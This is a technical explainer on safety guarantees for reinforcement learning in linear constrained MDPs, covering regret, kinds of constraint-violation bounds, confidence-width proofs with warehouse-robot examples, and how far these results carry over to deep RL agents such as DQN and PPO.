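# Safety Guarantees from Linear MDP Theory and What They Say about Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents

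## What is guaranteed, and for which kind of learner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. For example, a warehouse robot should deliver parcels quickly while keeping the time it spends too close to people within a set limit. It has to stay within that limit even while it is learning, because people are there from the first day.

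Theorists have proved that certain algorithms lose little reward compared with the best safe behaviour and exceed the budget by only a small total amount, or not at all if they are given some safe behaviour to start from. The proofs cover environments with a particular mathematical structure, most often the linear Markov decision process (linear MDP). For hard problems, engineers mostly build deep RL agents, which represent their policy or value estimates with a neural network. The standard deep RL agents come with no such proof. How much the linear theory implies for them depends a good deal on what the theorems bound.

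### Markov decision processes and cost budgets

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an environment by its states, the actions available to the agent, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the episodic version, as do most of the later safety papers. Each episode lasts $H$ steps, called the horizon, and then the environment resets. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total reward for an episode is between 0 and $H$.

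A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. For each state and step it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The value function $V^\pi_h(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode for an agent that stands in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

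$$Q^\pi_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi_{h+1}(s')\big],$$

that is, the reward now plus the expected value of wherever the action leads. An agent that knew the action values of the best policy would have nothing left to plan: it would take the action with the highest value in each state.

A constrained MDP attaches a second number to each action, its cost. For the robot this might be 1 for every step spent too close to a person and 0 otherwise. Cost has its own value function $V^\pi_c$, the expected total cost of an episode under $\pi$, and the problem becomes

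$$\max_\pi V^\pi_r \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_c \le b,$$

where $b$ is the budget. (Many papers turn this upside down and ask that a "utility" stay above a threshold. The mathematics is the same.)

A policy can satisfy a constraint on expected cost even if many of its runs exceed the budget. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to be random. Suppose a problem has a single step and two actions, where "fast" earns 1 and costs 1, "slow" earns 0 and costs 0, and the budget is 0.5. The only deterministic policy within the budget is "slow", which earns nothing. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin earns 0.5 on average and satisfies the constraint, because its expected cost is exactly 0.5, but half of its runs cost 1, twice the budget.

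### Regret, and four ways to count a violation

Regret is the reward that the agent loses during learning, compared with always following the best allowed policy $\pi^*$. Over $K$ episodes, with policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$,

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{\pi^*}_r - V^{\pi_k}_r\big).$$

An agent that never improved would lose the same amount every episode, so its regret would grow in proportion to the number of episodes, $K$. Theorists aim for regret that grows like $\sqrt{K}$. The bound on average loss per episode then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, so after 10,000 episodes it is a tenth of what it was after 100. Papers usually state these results in $\tilde{O}(\cdot)$ notation, which leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

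When there is a constraint, single terms of this sum can be negative, as Efroni and colleagues note, because a policy that exceeds the budget may earn more than the best policy that stays within it. Low regret is therefore no evidence of safety, and every theorem in this area bounds constraint violation separately. Four types of bound are common, and papers with nearly the same title use different ones.

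Write $C_k$ for the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$. The weakest measure is the offsetting violation,

$$\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k - b)\Big]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Cheap episodes pay for expensive ones. The excess-only violation moves the bracket inside the sum,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,[C_k - b]_+ ,$$

so that an episode under budget counts as 0 and earns no credit. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent runs two episodes, with expected costs of 15 and 35. The offsetting violation is $-10 + 10 = 0$. The excess-only violation is $0 + 10 = 10$. If the agent carries on alternating for 1,000 episodes, the offsetting violation is still 0 and the excess-only violation has reached 5,000.

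Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an agent can be unsafe in every second episode and still score zero on the offsetting measure, even though driving the next lap overcautiously does not undo a car's crash into a wall. They attribute the cancellations to real oscillations in a popular family of algorithms rather than to loose analysis. In their simulations, the excess-only total of the unmodified algorithms did not level off. They call the offsetting and excess-only measures "weak" and "strong" regret, while other researchers use "soft" and "hard" violation. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, explain that any bound on the excess-only violation also bounds the offsetting one, but the converse fails.

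Even a good excess-only bound allows bad episodes. If the total excess over 10,000 episodes is at most 1,000, then at most 200 episodes can exceed the budget by 5 or more, because 201 such episodes would add up to at least 1,005. The bound doesn't determine which episodes these are or whether any of them is disastrous. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves both kinds of summed bound and states that neither implies safety in each episode during learning.

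Episode-wise safety closes that gap by requiring $C_k \le b$ for every $k$. The agent in the example violates this requirement as soon as it deploys the policy that costs 35. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave the first computationally efficient algorithm that meets the requirement in a linear constrained MDP. However, $C_k$ is still an expectation, so the coin-tossing policy passes. The guarantee also holds only with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a $\delta$ chosen in advance, so at $\delta = 0.01$ up to one training run in a hundred may violate the requirement.

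Step-wise safety limits the cost of each action, $c_h(s,a) \le \tau$, at every step of every episode, instead of limiting the episode's total cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) introduced algorithms for linear MDPs that, with high probability, never violate such a constraint during learning. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, found and repaired an error in the 2021 paper's regret proof. If each step costs at most $\tau$, an episode costs at most $H\tau$, so step-wise safety implies episode-wise safety for a budget of that size. Episode-wise safety does not imply step-wise safety. For example, an episode of 100 steps that costs 15 in total may contain 15 steps at the maximum cost of 1, which is within a budget of 25 but exceeds a step limit of 0.25. The stricter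 standard is better for hazards such as collisions, where a single step can do the harm. It would be needlessly tight for the drone that Kitamura and colleagues describe, which can safely use high power in short bursts but must not empty its battery.

### The linear MDP

All of these results need some way to generalise from the states the agent has visited to those it has not. In a linear MDP the feature map provides it. A feature map $\phi$ turns each state and action into a list of $d$ numbers. Following Jin and colleagues, and with cost added, an environment is a linear MDP if for every step $h$

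$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(s')\rangle, \qquad r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h\rangle, \qquad c_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \gamma_h\rangle .$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The learner knows $\phi$ from the start but does not know $\mu_h$, which encodes the transition probabilities. In the general form, it does not know $\theta_h$ or $\gamma_h$ either. The vectors are normalised so that $\phi(s,a)$ has length at most 1 and the unknown vectors have length at most $\sqrt{d}$.

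The simplest example is a small tabular problem, one whose states and actions fit in a table. Let there be two states, aisle and dock, and two actions, slow and fast. That makes four state-action pairs, so take $d = 4$ and give each pair a feature of its own:

- aisle, slow: $(1,0,0,0)$
- aisle, fast: $(0,1,0,0)$
- dock, slow: $(0,0,1,0)$
- dock, fast: $(0,0,0,1)$

If going fast in the aisle reaches the dock with probability 0.9 and has reward 0.5 and cost 0.3, then the second entries of $\mu_h(\text{dock})$, $\theta_h$ and $\gamma_h$ are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying each vector by $(0,1,0,0)$ picks out its second entry. The same construction makes every finite MDP a linear MDP.

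Using one feature per state-action pair is also useless at scale, because $d$ is then the number of pairs. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues, which has no safety constraint, has regret of $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{d^3H^3T})$, where $T = HK$ is the total number of steps. The number of states does not appear in that formula, but with one feature per pair, $d$ grows with it. Jamieson's 2026 university lecture *Linear Function Approximation* puts the number of possible Atari screens at around $10^{60{,}000}$.

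The assumption becomes restrictive when $d$ is much smaller than the number of entries in the table. For example, an environment might have a million states but only two features, which are never negative and always add up to 1. Every action in every state then draws its next state from a blend of the same two distributions. An action with features $(0.7, 0.3)$ uses the first distribution 70% of the time and the second 30%. If $\theta_h = (1, 0.2)$, its reward is $0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76$. An agent in such an environment has very little to learn, and it can learn about the whole environment from a few thousand steps in any part of it. Real environments do not obviously have this structure, which is the main reason to be careful with the theorems.

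What the structure buys is that the action values of every policy are linear in the features. Put the definition into the Bellman equation and $\phi$ factors out:

$$Q^\pi_h(s,a) = \Big\langle \phi(s,a),\; \theta_h + \sum_{s'} \mu_h(s')\,V^\pi_{h+1}(s') \Big\rangle .$$

The policy itself can be arbitrarily irregular. Cost values obey the same formula with $\gamma_h$ in place of $\theta_h$, so a learner can estimate both by linear regression, whose error bars are well understood. Assuming only that the *optimal* values are linear is much weaker and not enough for these algorithms. Bellman completeness is stronger than that assumption but weaker than the linear MDP assumption.

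The definition also requires the feature map $\phi$ to be known. Jamieson lists polynomials, one-hot indicators like the ones above, and a fixed neural-network embedding as possible feature maps. A network whose weights were frozen before learning began could therefore supply $\phi$, although nothing guarantees that the environment is linear in those features. A network that keeps changing while the agent learns does not fit the definition.

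The term "linear MDP" does not always mean the same thing. In *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020) use it for a model whose transition features depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. They note that neither this model nor the usual one contains the other. Zhou and colleagues do not assume that the feature map is known. They assume that some suitable $\phi$ exists and that a finite list of candidate models contains the true one.

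Side by side, the guarantees look like this. The safety slack $\xi$ is the margin by which some policy stays under the budget.

| Result | Violation measure | Violation | Regret | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | offsetting | $\tilde{O}(dH^{2.5}\sqrt{T})$ | $\tilde{O}(dH^{2.5}\sqrt{T})$ | feature maps, a value for the slack |
| Yu and colleagues | offsetting; excess-only in a variant | $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{K})$ | $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{K})$ | feature map |
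| Kitamura and colleagues | every episode | none | $\tilde{O}(\xi^{-1}\sqrt{d^5H^8K})$ | feature map, a safe policy with slack $\xi$ |
| Roknilamouki and colleagues | every step | none | order $\sqrt{K}$, larger for small $\tau$ | feature map, a safe action in every state |
| Zhou and colleagues | excess-only | order $\sqrt{K}$ (returned policies) | order $K^{3/4}$ (returned policies) | candidate models, positive slack |

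Stronger safety guarantees require more prior knowledge. A learner that begins with no knowledge of what is unsafe can find out only by trying, so it cannot avoid every unsafe choice. Zero-violation results therefore assume that the learner is given something safe to do from the start.

In the last row, Zhou and colleagues' tightest bounds cover the policies their algorithm returns but not the random actions it also takes to learn the features. This matters for a physical robot because the algorithm must keep taking random actions throughout to achieve the $\sqrt{K}$ rate. When the analysis counts violations during exploration, the hard-violation bound worsens to order $K^{7/8}$, and even that omits some of the steps the robot would take.

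### How a deep RL agent differs

The deep Q-network (DQN) is the classic deep RL agent that estimates action values. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven Atari games from pixels alone, and it beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. The network takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and passes them through two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units. A final linear layer outputs an estimated value for each action. During training, the agent stores its experience in a memory, draws random samples from it, and adjusts the weights to move each estimate towards the reward received plus the network's own estimate for the next state.

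DQN's final layer resembles linear theory only in form. For each action, its estimate is a linear function of 256 numbers, as in the formula for $Q^\pi_h$. But those numbers come from the earlier layers, which change with every training step. The regression targets change too, because they depend on the weights. And a network can represent a game's values perfectly well even if the game's *transitions* aren't linear in those 256 numbers.

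Exploration differs just as much. DQN picks a random action with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stays there, and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. So even late in training, one decision in ten is random, however often the agent has visited the state. Unlike DQN, the algorithms with guarantees compute a confidence width, a bound on the error in their estimate at each state and action, and use it to guide both exploration and caution.

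PPO (proximal policy optimization) works on the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use one network that outputs action probabilities and a learned value function that helps to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. That judgement is the advantage $\hat{A}$. If $\rho$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

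$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big).$$

If an action had probability 0.10 and went well, then with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the objective stops improving once the probability passes 0.12, so that evidence no longer pushes the probability up. Keeping steps small matters in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and $-0.39$ without it, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the clipped objective and its value function as the background for training language models.

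"Pessimistic" means different things in PPO and in safe reinforcement learning. Schulman and colleagues call PPO's clipped objective pessimistic because it is a lower bound on the unclipped one. In safe reinforcement learning, pessimism means subtracting the confidence width from estimated safety. PPO does not do this, and its basic form has no cost or budget. Practitioners usually add a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on cost that rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when the agent stays within it.

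The theorem of Ding and colleagues does not carry over to PPO as people run it, although their algorithm has PPO in its name and shares the idea of combining small policy steps with a multiplier. Their algorithm computes its policy by an exact formula and fits its values by least squares on known features, with a bonus for uncertainty. It uses no neural network.

### Three readings of the question

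To ask what these guarantees imply for deep RL agents is to ask at least three things, and they can have different answers.

On the literal reading, the question is whether the theorem's conditions on both the environment and the algorithm hold. The small warehouse with four features meets the environment conditions automatically, but DQN running in it still gets no guarantee, because the theorems are about learners that fit a regression and track its uncertainty. The literal answer for unmodified DQN and PPO is therefore no, regardless of the environment's features. The answer is less obvious for agents built to resemble the theory, such as those that learn on top of a frozen network or use networks so wide that they train almost like linear models (the neural tangent kernel regime).

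To read a bound predictively is to use it to estimate or rank what one measures, even where the theorem does not apply. Physicists often use formulas outside their proven range and judge them by whether they work. Estimating is harder than ranking. Suppose an episode's cost is at most 100 and the budget is 25. Then 1,000 episodes can exceed the budget by at most 75,000 in total, so a bound of 80,000 on the excess is true but vacuous. Such a bound might still rank agents correctly. For instance, the regret bound of Kitamura and colleagues grows as the slack $\xi$ shrinks, so an experimenter could tighten a neural agent's budget and see whether it loses more reward. Qualitative predictions count as well. Müller and colleagues analyse, in small tabular problems, an oscillation that others had already observed in practice.

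Under the design reading, the question is whether an idea from the proof makes a neural agent safer or more efficient. The environment need not be linear, and the evidence is an ordinary comparison of the same agent with and without the idea. In addition to proving their theorems, Zhou and colleagues run an approximate neural-network version of their method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. The theorems require the true transition model to be on a finite list, which nobody can check for a simulated robot, so the guarantee does not cover the neural version's results.

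## How a safety proof works in a linear MDP

The algorithms in the table above have different guarantees, but most of them estimate values by regression and use confidence widths to guide exploration and caution. Most of the work in the proofs is showing that these widths are valid and shrink fast enough.

### Regression on past episodes

In a linear MDP the action values of every policy are linear in the features. The proofs need slightly more than that, because a learner in the middle of training doesn't know any policy's true values. It has a working estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ of how good each state is at the next step, with bonuses added and extreme numbers clipped, and this may not be the value function of any policy at all. Fortunately the same algebra works for an arbitrary function $V$ of the next state:

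$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big] = \Big\langle \phi(s,a),\; \sum_{s'} \mu_h(s')\,V(s') \Big\rangle .$$

The sum on the right does not depend on the current state or action. So for any estimate of the values at step $h+1$, the correct backup to step $h$ is a linear function with $d$ unknown weights. This property is called Bellman completeness. Under the normalisation that Kitamura and colleagues use, the weight vector has length at most $H\sqrt d$ if $V$ lies between 0 and $H$.

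The learner starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards. For step $h$ it looks up what happened at that step in each past episode $i$: the features $\phi_i$ of the action it took, and its current estimate $\hat V_{h+1}(s'_i)$ for the state that followed. That number is a noisy sample of the expectation above, since the environment drew only one next state. Ridge regression then finds the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty $\rho\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights:

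$$\hat w = \Lambda^{-1}\sum_i \phi_i\,\hat V_{h+1}(s'_i), \qquad \Lambda = \rho I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top .$$

The penalty $\rho$ is usually 1. The data matrix $\Lambda$ records which directions in feature space the agent has tried and how often, but not the outcomes.

### The confidence width

The estimate $\langle\phi(s,a),\hat w\rangle$ can be wrong because the samples are noisy and because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every state, action and episode at once, the error is no larger than

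$$\beta\,\lVert\phi(s,a)\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}}, \qquad \text{where } \lVert\phi\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}} = \sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

This is the confidence width. It comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the error by the product of two factors. The first is the overall error in the weights, which is the same for all actions and is at most $\beta$. The second is the length of the feature vector, measured with the inverse data matrix. This length is small in directions with plenty of data and large elsewhere. The bound is called "elliptical" because points of equal length form an ellipse.

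Suppose a warehouse robot makes a single decision per episode, which route to take, and a route's two features are the shares of it that run through the main aisle and the side aisle. The main aisle is $(1,0)$, the side aisle is $(0,1)$, and a mixed route is $(0.7,0.3)$. The robot has taken the main aisle 99 times and nothing else. With $\rho=1$, the data matrix has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the lengths are

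- main aisle: $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.10$
- mixed route: $\sqrt{0.49/100 + 0.09/1} = 0.31$
- side aisle: $\sqrt{1/1} = 1.00$

Another 900 trips down the main aisle would reduce the length for that route to 0.03, but the length for the mixed route would barely change, at 0.30, and the length for the side aisle would stay at 1. Eight trips down the side aisle instead would reduce the length for the side aisle to 0.33 and the length for the mixed route to 0.12, even though the robot has never taken the mixed route. This is why a learner with $d$ features doesn't need to visit every state.

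### Why the widths add up slowly

The side aisle shows that some widths may stay large forever. The proofs only require the widths of the actions the agent takes to have a small sum, which the elliptical potential lemma guarantees.

The determinant of $\Lambda$ measures how much the agent has learned in all directions together. Each new observation multiplies it by $1+\lVert\phi\rVert^2_{\Lambda^{-1}}$. In the example the determinant is 100. One more trip down the main aisle takes it to 101, while one trip down the side aisle doubles it to 200. So every time the agent does something it is very unsure about, the determinant jumps. But it has a ceiling: with $\rho=1$ and feature vectors no longer than 1, it cannot exceed $(1+K/d)^d$ after $K$ observations. There is room for only so many jumps. Taking logarithms gives

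$$\sum_{k=1}^K \lVert\phi_k\rVert^2_{\Lambda_k^{-1}} \le 2d\log(1+K/d), \qquad \text{so}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^K \lVert\phi_k\rVert_{\Lambda_k^{-1}} \le \sqrt{2dK\log(1+K/d)} .$$

With two features and 10,000 decisions, the lengths add up to at most 584, or an average of at most 0.058. After a million decisions, the average is at most 0.0072. The bound on the total grows roughly as $\sqrt K$, which is where the $\sqrt K$ in the regret bounds comes from.

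The argument works only if $\Lambda$ keeps growing in fixed coordinates, but a deep RL agent changes its features as it trains. The agent could recompute $\Lambda$ from stored experience after each change, but its determinant could then fall, and the lemma would not limit how often the widths became large again.

### Optimism bounds regret

An optimistic learner adds the width to its estimate and then picks the policy that looks best. At the last step of an episode, estimate plus width is at least the true value. If the inflated values at step $h+1$ are at least the true optimal ones, the backup to step $h$ preserves this, because the width covers the regression error. By induction the inflated value $\hat V_k$ of the starting state is never below the best policy's value. The regret in episode $k$ is therefore no more than the amount by which the learner overrates the policy it has just chosen:

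$$V^{*} - V^{\pi_k} \;\le\; \hat V_k - V^{\pi_k} \;\le\; 2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H \lVert\phi(s_h,a_h)\rVert_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\Big].$$

The right-hand side now depends only on the widths along the agent's own path, not on the best policy. The potential lemma bounds the sum of these widths.

Suppose the main aisle earns the robot 0.5 and the side aisle 0.2, without noise, and $\beta=1$, which is large enough here because the true weight vectors are shorter than 1. After 99 trips down the main aisle, the regression estimates are 0.495 for the main aisle and 0 for the side aisle, where the robot has no data. Adding the widths gives 0.595 and 1, so the robot tries the side aisle. After five trips there, the side aisle's estimate plus width is $0.167+0.408=0.575$, which is below 0.595, so the robot goes back to the main aisle. Each of the five trips earned 0.3 less than a trip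 down the main aisle would have, for a total loss of 1.5 units of reward.

In a problem with many steps, $\beta$ has to be larger. If the regression targets were fixed in advance, a multiplier of order $H\sqrt d$ would be enough. But the learner uses the same episodes to compute $\hat V_{h+1}$ and to back it up, so a value function that is partly a product of chance can look better than it is. The proof therefore needs an error bound that holds for every value function the algorithm could produce. It approximates this infinite family with a finite list, and $\beta$ grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. Each function in the family depends on a data matrix with $d^2$ entries, so the logarithm is of order $d^2$ and $\beta$ is of order $dH$. Multiplying $\beta$ by the sum of the widths over $H$ steps gives regret of order $H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$, which is the bound of Jin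 and colleagues for learning without a constraint.

### Pessimism secures safety

Now suppose that a limit of 0.35 applies to the cost of each trip, and that the true costs are 0.1 in the main aisle and 0.6 in the side aisle. Each of the optimistic robot's five excursions broke the limit. A pessimistic robot adds the width to the estimated cost and takes only routes whose total stays below 0.35. After the same 99 trips, it faces these numbers:

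| Route | True cost | Estimated cost | Estimate plus width | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main aisle | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | yes |
| mixed route | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.38 | no |
| side aisle | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 | no |

The side aisle looks like the safest of the three routes on the estimates alone, because the regression sets the cost of anything unfamiliar to zero. The width corrects for that but also rules out the mixed route, which is safe. A route with a quarter of its length in the side aisle passes, at 0.335, so the robot can learn about the side aisle a little at a time. After the robot takes that route 100 times, the figure for the mixed route falls to 0.336 and the robot may use it, while the side aisle stays forbidden, at 0.93.

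The safety half of the proof is short. If the width is valid, the true cost is at most the estimate plus the width, so any policy that passes the check is within the limit. This holds even if the widths never shrink, though a learner with extremely large widths would learn nothing. Widths that are too small are more dangerous, because an unconstrained agent may then settle for a poor policy, while a constrained one may do the harm it was supposed to avoid. Any neural substitute for the width therefore has to be judged with underestimates treated as more serious than overestimates.

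### Algorithms that tolerate violations

At the start, when every width is large, the pessimistic check may reject every policy. An algorithm without a known safe policy must still choose one, so it is usually optimistic about safety too.

In each episode, OPDOP, the algorithm of Ding and colleagues, shifts its policy slightly towards actions with a high combined score, which is estimated reward plus a multiplier times estimated safety. It then updates the multiplier from the estimated cost and re-estimates both values by ridge regression. Because it adds the width to estimated safety as well as to estimated reward, the multiplier responds to a cost that is systematically underestimated. By the potential lemma, the total underestimate is of order $\sqrt K$, so the total violation can be too.

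To bound the violation, Ding and colleagues first show that for every penalty weight $Y$ between 0 and a cap $\chi$,

$$\text{regret} + Y\times\text{(total cost over budget)} \;\le\; R,$$

where $R$ is of order $\sqrt K$. Setting $Y=0$ bounds the regret. Setting $Y=\chi$ nearly bounds the violation, except that regret can be negative. The safety slack closes this gap. If some policy stays under budget by a margin $\xi$, one unit of excess cost can buy at most $H/\xi$ units of extra reward, and the algorithm sets its cap at twice that. Suppose the exchange rate is at most 4, the cap is 8 and $R=1{,}000$. Each unit of violation then adds 8 to the left-hand side and regret can take back at most 4, so the violation is at most 250. The argument works with totals throughout, which is why the guarantee covers only the offsetting measure. (How the multiplier oscillates in practice is a matter for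 a later section.)

The bound of order $dH^{2.5}\sqrt T$ has one fewer factor of $\sqrt d$ than the bound of Jin and colleagues because the model is different. Ding and colleagues write the transition probabilities as $\langle\psi(s,a,s'),\theta_h\rangle$, with features that depend on the next state. The unknown vector $\theta_h$ is the same whichever value function the learner backs up, so the regression can use each past episode with the value estimate made at the time, and a multiplier of order $H\sqrt d$ suffices. However, this model can need more features. The small warehouse of the previous section, with two states and two actions, needs four features as a linear MDP and eight here.

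Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff published an algorithm for the linear MDP proper in 2024. Kitamura and colleagues report that its regret and its excess-only violation both grow as $\sqrt K$. The computation it needs grows as $K^H$. For 10,000 episodes, $K^H$ is $10^{16}$ with four steps per episode and $10^{40}$ with ten. The result shows what can be achieved with a given amount of data, but the algorithm as analysed needs too much computation to run on any but the shortest problems.

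### A known safe policy and a rule for using it

OPSE-LCMDP, the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues, avoids violations altogether. Its user has to supply a policy $\pi^{\text{sf}}$ that is under budget by at least $\xi$. The algorithm can fall back on this policy whenever no other policy passes the pessimistic check. The fallback policy may be far from the best one, so the algorithm must not use it too often if regret is to stay low.

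Kitamura and colleagues first work out the rule for a problem with a single decision per episode. The learner deploys the safe policy if its confidence width for that policy's safety is more than $\xi/2$, and otherwise it optimises. The robot's safe policy is to take the main aisle, which has a slack of $\xi = 0.35-0.10 = 0.25$, so the threshold is 0.125. After $n$ trips the width is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, which reaches 0.125 after 63 trips. From then on, the width is small enough for the safe policy to pass the safety check, with some margin left for policies close to it.

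A safe policy may visit many states, so in general its width has to shrink in several directions. Even so, the number of times it is deployed grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes $K$. The rule deploys the safe policy only when its width exceeds $\xi/2$, so each deployment adds at least about $\xi^2/4\beta^2$ to the sum of squared lengths. By the potential lemma, that sum is at most $2d\log(1+K/d)$, so there can be at most roughly $8d\beta^2\log(1+K/d)/\xi^2$ deployments. For the full linear MDP, the bound is of order $d^3H^4\xi^{-2}\log K$. Halving the slack $\xi$ allows four times as many deployments, while going from a thousand episodes to a million only doubles the logarithm.

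After this phase, the agent can still lose reward because the best safe policy may use its entire budget, in which case it fails the pessimistic check as long as its width is above zero. The proof handles this by mixing the best policy with a safe policy that costs less. For example, if the budget is 25, the safe policy might cost 20 and need a margin of 1, while the best policy costs 25 and needs a margin of 4. An agent that chooses between them with a fair coin has an expected cost of 22.5 and needs a margin of 2.5, so it passes the check with a total of exactly 25. This mixture earns less than the best policy, and the algorithm makes up the difference with an extra exploration bonus proportional to the width divided by $\xi$. When the margins have fallen to a tenth of their size, the mixture can follow the best policy 92% of the time. The algorithm never computes the mixture; the proof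 only needs it to exist, because the algorithm chooses a policy that it estimates to be at least as good. The extra bonus adds the factor $1/\xi$ in front of the $\sqrt K$ in the regret bound.

In a problem with many steps, the algorithm still has to find a policy that is optimistic about reward and passes the check. OPSE-LCMDP searches a family of policies indexed by a weight $\lambda$. Each policy picks actions at random, favouring those with a high sum of optimistic reward, extra bonus and $\lambda$ times pessimistic safety. In each episode the algorithm first tests the largest permitted $\lambda$, which gives the most cautious policy. If that policy fails the check, the algorithm deploys $\pi^{\text{sf}}$. If $\lambda=0$ passes, it uses that. Otherwise it uses bisection to find a small $\lambda$ that passes. The estimated safety of the policy can change by a factor of order $(KH)^H$ per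 unit of $\lambda$, so a fine enough grid would contain exponentially many values to test. Bisection needs only about the logarithm of that number of tests, which is of order $H$ up to logarithmic factors.

The method handles only one constraint, because with two or more there is no single interval to halve. The analysis also requires every episode to start in the same state, because it measures confidence in the safe policy from that state.

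Some dependence on the slack is unavoidable. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $1/\xi^2$ for problems with a single decision, but whether $1/\xi$ has to multiply $\sqrt K$ is an open question. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, study how many samples a learner needs to return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best when it doesn't have to explore. The learner has a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action, so it can do no harm while it learns. If the policy may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$, their bound is of order $d^2\bar H^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $\bar H$ is the effective horizon of a problem that discounts future reward. If the policy may not exceed the budget at all, the bound grows by a factor of $(\bar H/\xi)^2$. With an effective horizon of 100, that factor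 is 100 for a slack of 10 and 10,000 for a slack of 1.

The learner has to aim for a stricter budget than the real one as a safety margin, and it needs the extra samples to make its estimates accurate enough to keep that margin small. The policy that Liu and colleagues return is drawn at random from all the policies computed during training, and their "strict" guarantee holds only for the average over that draw, so the policy drawn may be over budget.

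### Safety at every step

When a safety limit applies to each single action, the learner needs a safe fallback in every state. SLUCB-QVI, the main algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, must be given one safe action per state and the exact cost of each. It splits every feature vector into a part that points along the safe action's features and a part perpendicular to them. The cost of the first part follows from the known cost, so the learner estimates only the cost of the second and applies the confidence width only there. The safe action's perpendicular part is zero, so the action passes the safety check before the learner has collected any data, and no waiting phase is needed.

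If the costs of the safe actions are unknown, the agent can estimate them by playing each action between $16\log K/\Delta^2$ and $64\log K/\Delta^2$ times, where $K$ is the number of episodes and $\Delta$ is the action's margin below the cost limit. With 10,000 episodes and a margin of 0.25, each action needs between about 2,400 and 9,400 plays for each state and step. In a problem with many states, the agent would never finish estimating the costs.

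The algorithm also needs a way to approach unfamiliar actions gradually, as the robot did with its quarter-length detour. Formally, the available actions must be star-convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between the safe action's features and those of any other action belongs to some available action. Without this, the agent can get stuck. For example, if the only two actions have features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and both are safe, the agent may play the one it knows forever and never find out that the other earns more. A game controller with a handful of buttons fails the requirement. For such cases the paper offers a randomised version, RSLUCB-QVI, which chooses between actions at random. Its guarantee covers each step's expected cost over that random choice, so an individual action may exceed the limit.

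Roknilamouki and colleagues found an error in the part of this paper's regret proof that deals with the finite list of value functions. Without constraints, a value function is a maximum over a fixed set of actions, so small changes in the estimates change the maximum only slightly, and a short list is enough. With constraints, the maximum is over the actions that currently pass the safety check, and that set depends on the data. Suppose the agent may drive at any speed from 0 to 1/3 or from 2/3 to 1 and wants to go as fast as it safely can. If the estimated safe limit falls from 0.67 to 0.66, the best permitted speed drops from 0.67 to 0.33. Roknilamouki and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example of this kind in which the list needs at least as many entries as there are states. They show that such jumps cannot happen when the actions are star-convex, and their repaired bound is larger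 only by a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\tau)}$, where $\tau$ is the limit.

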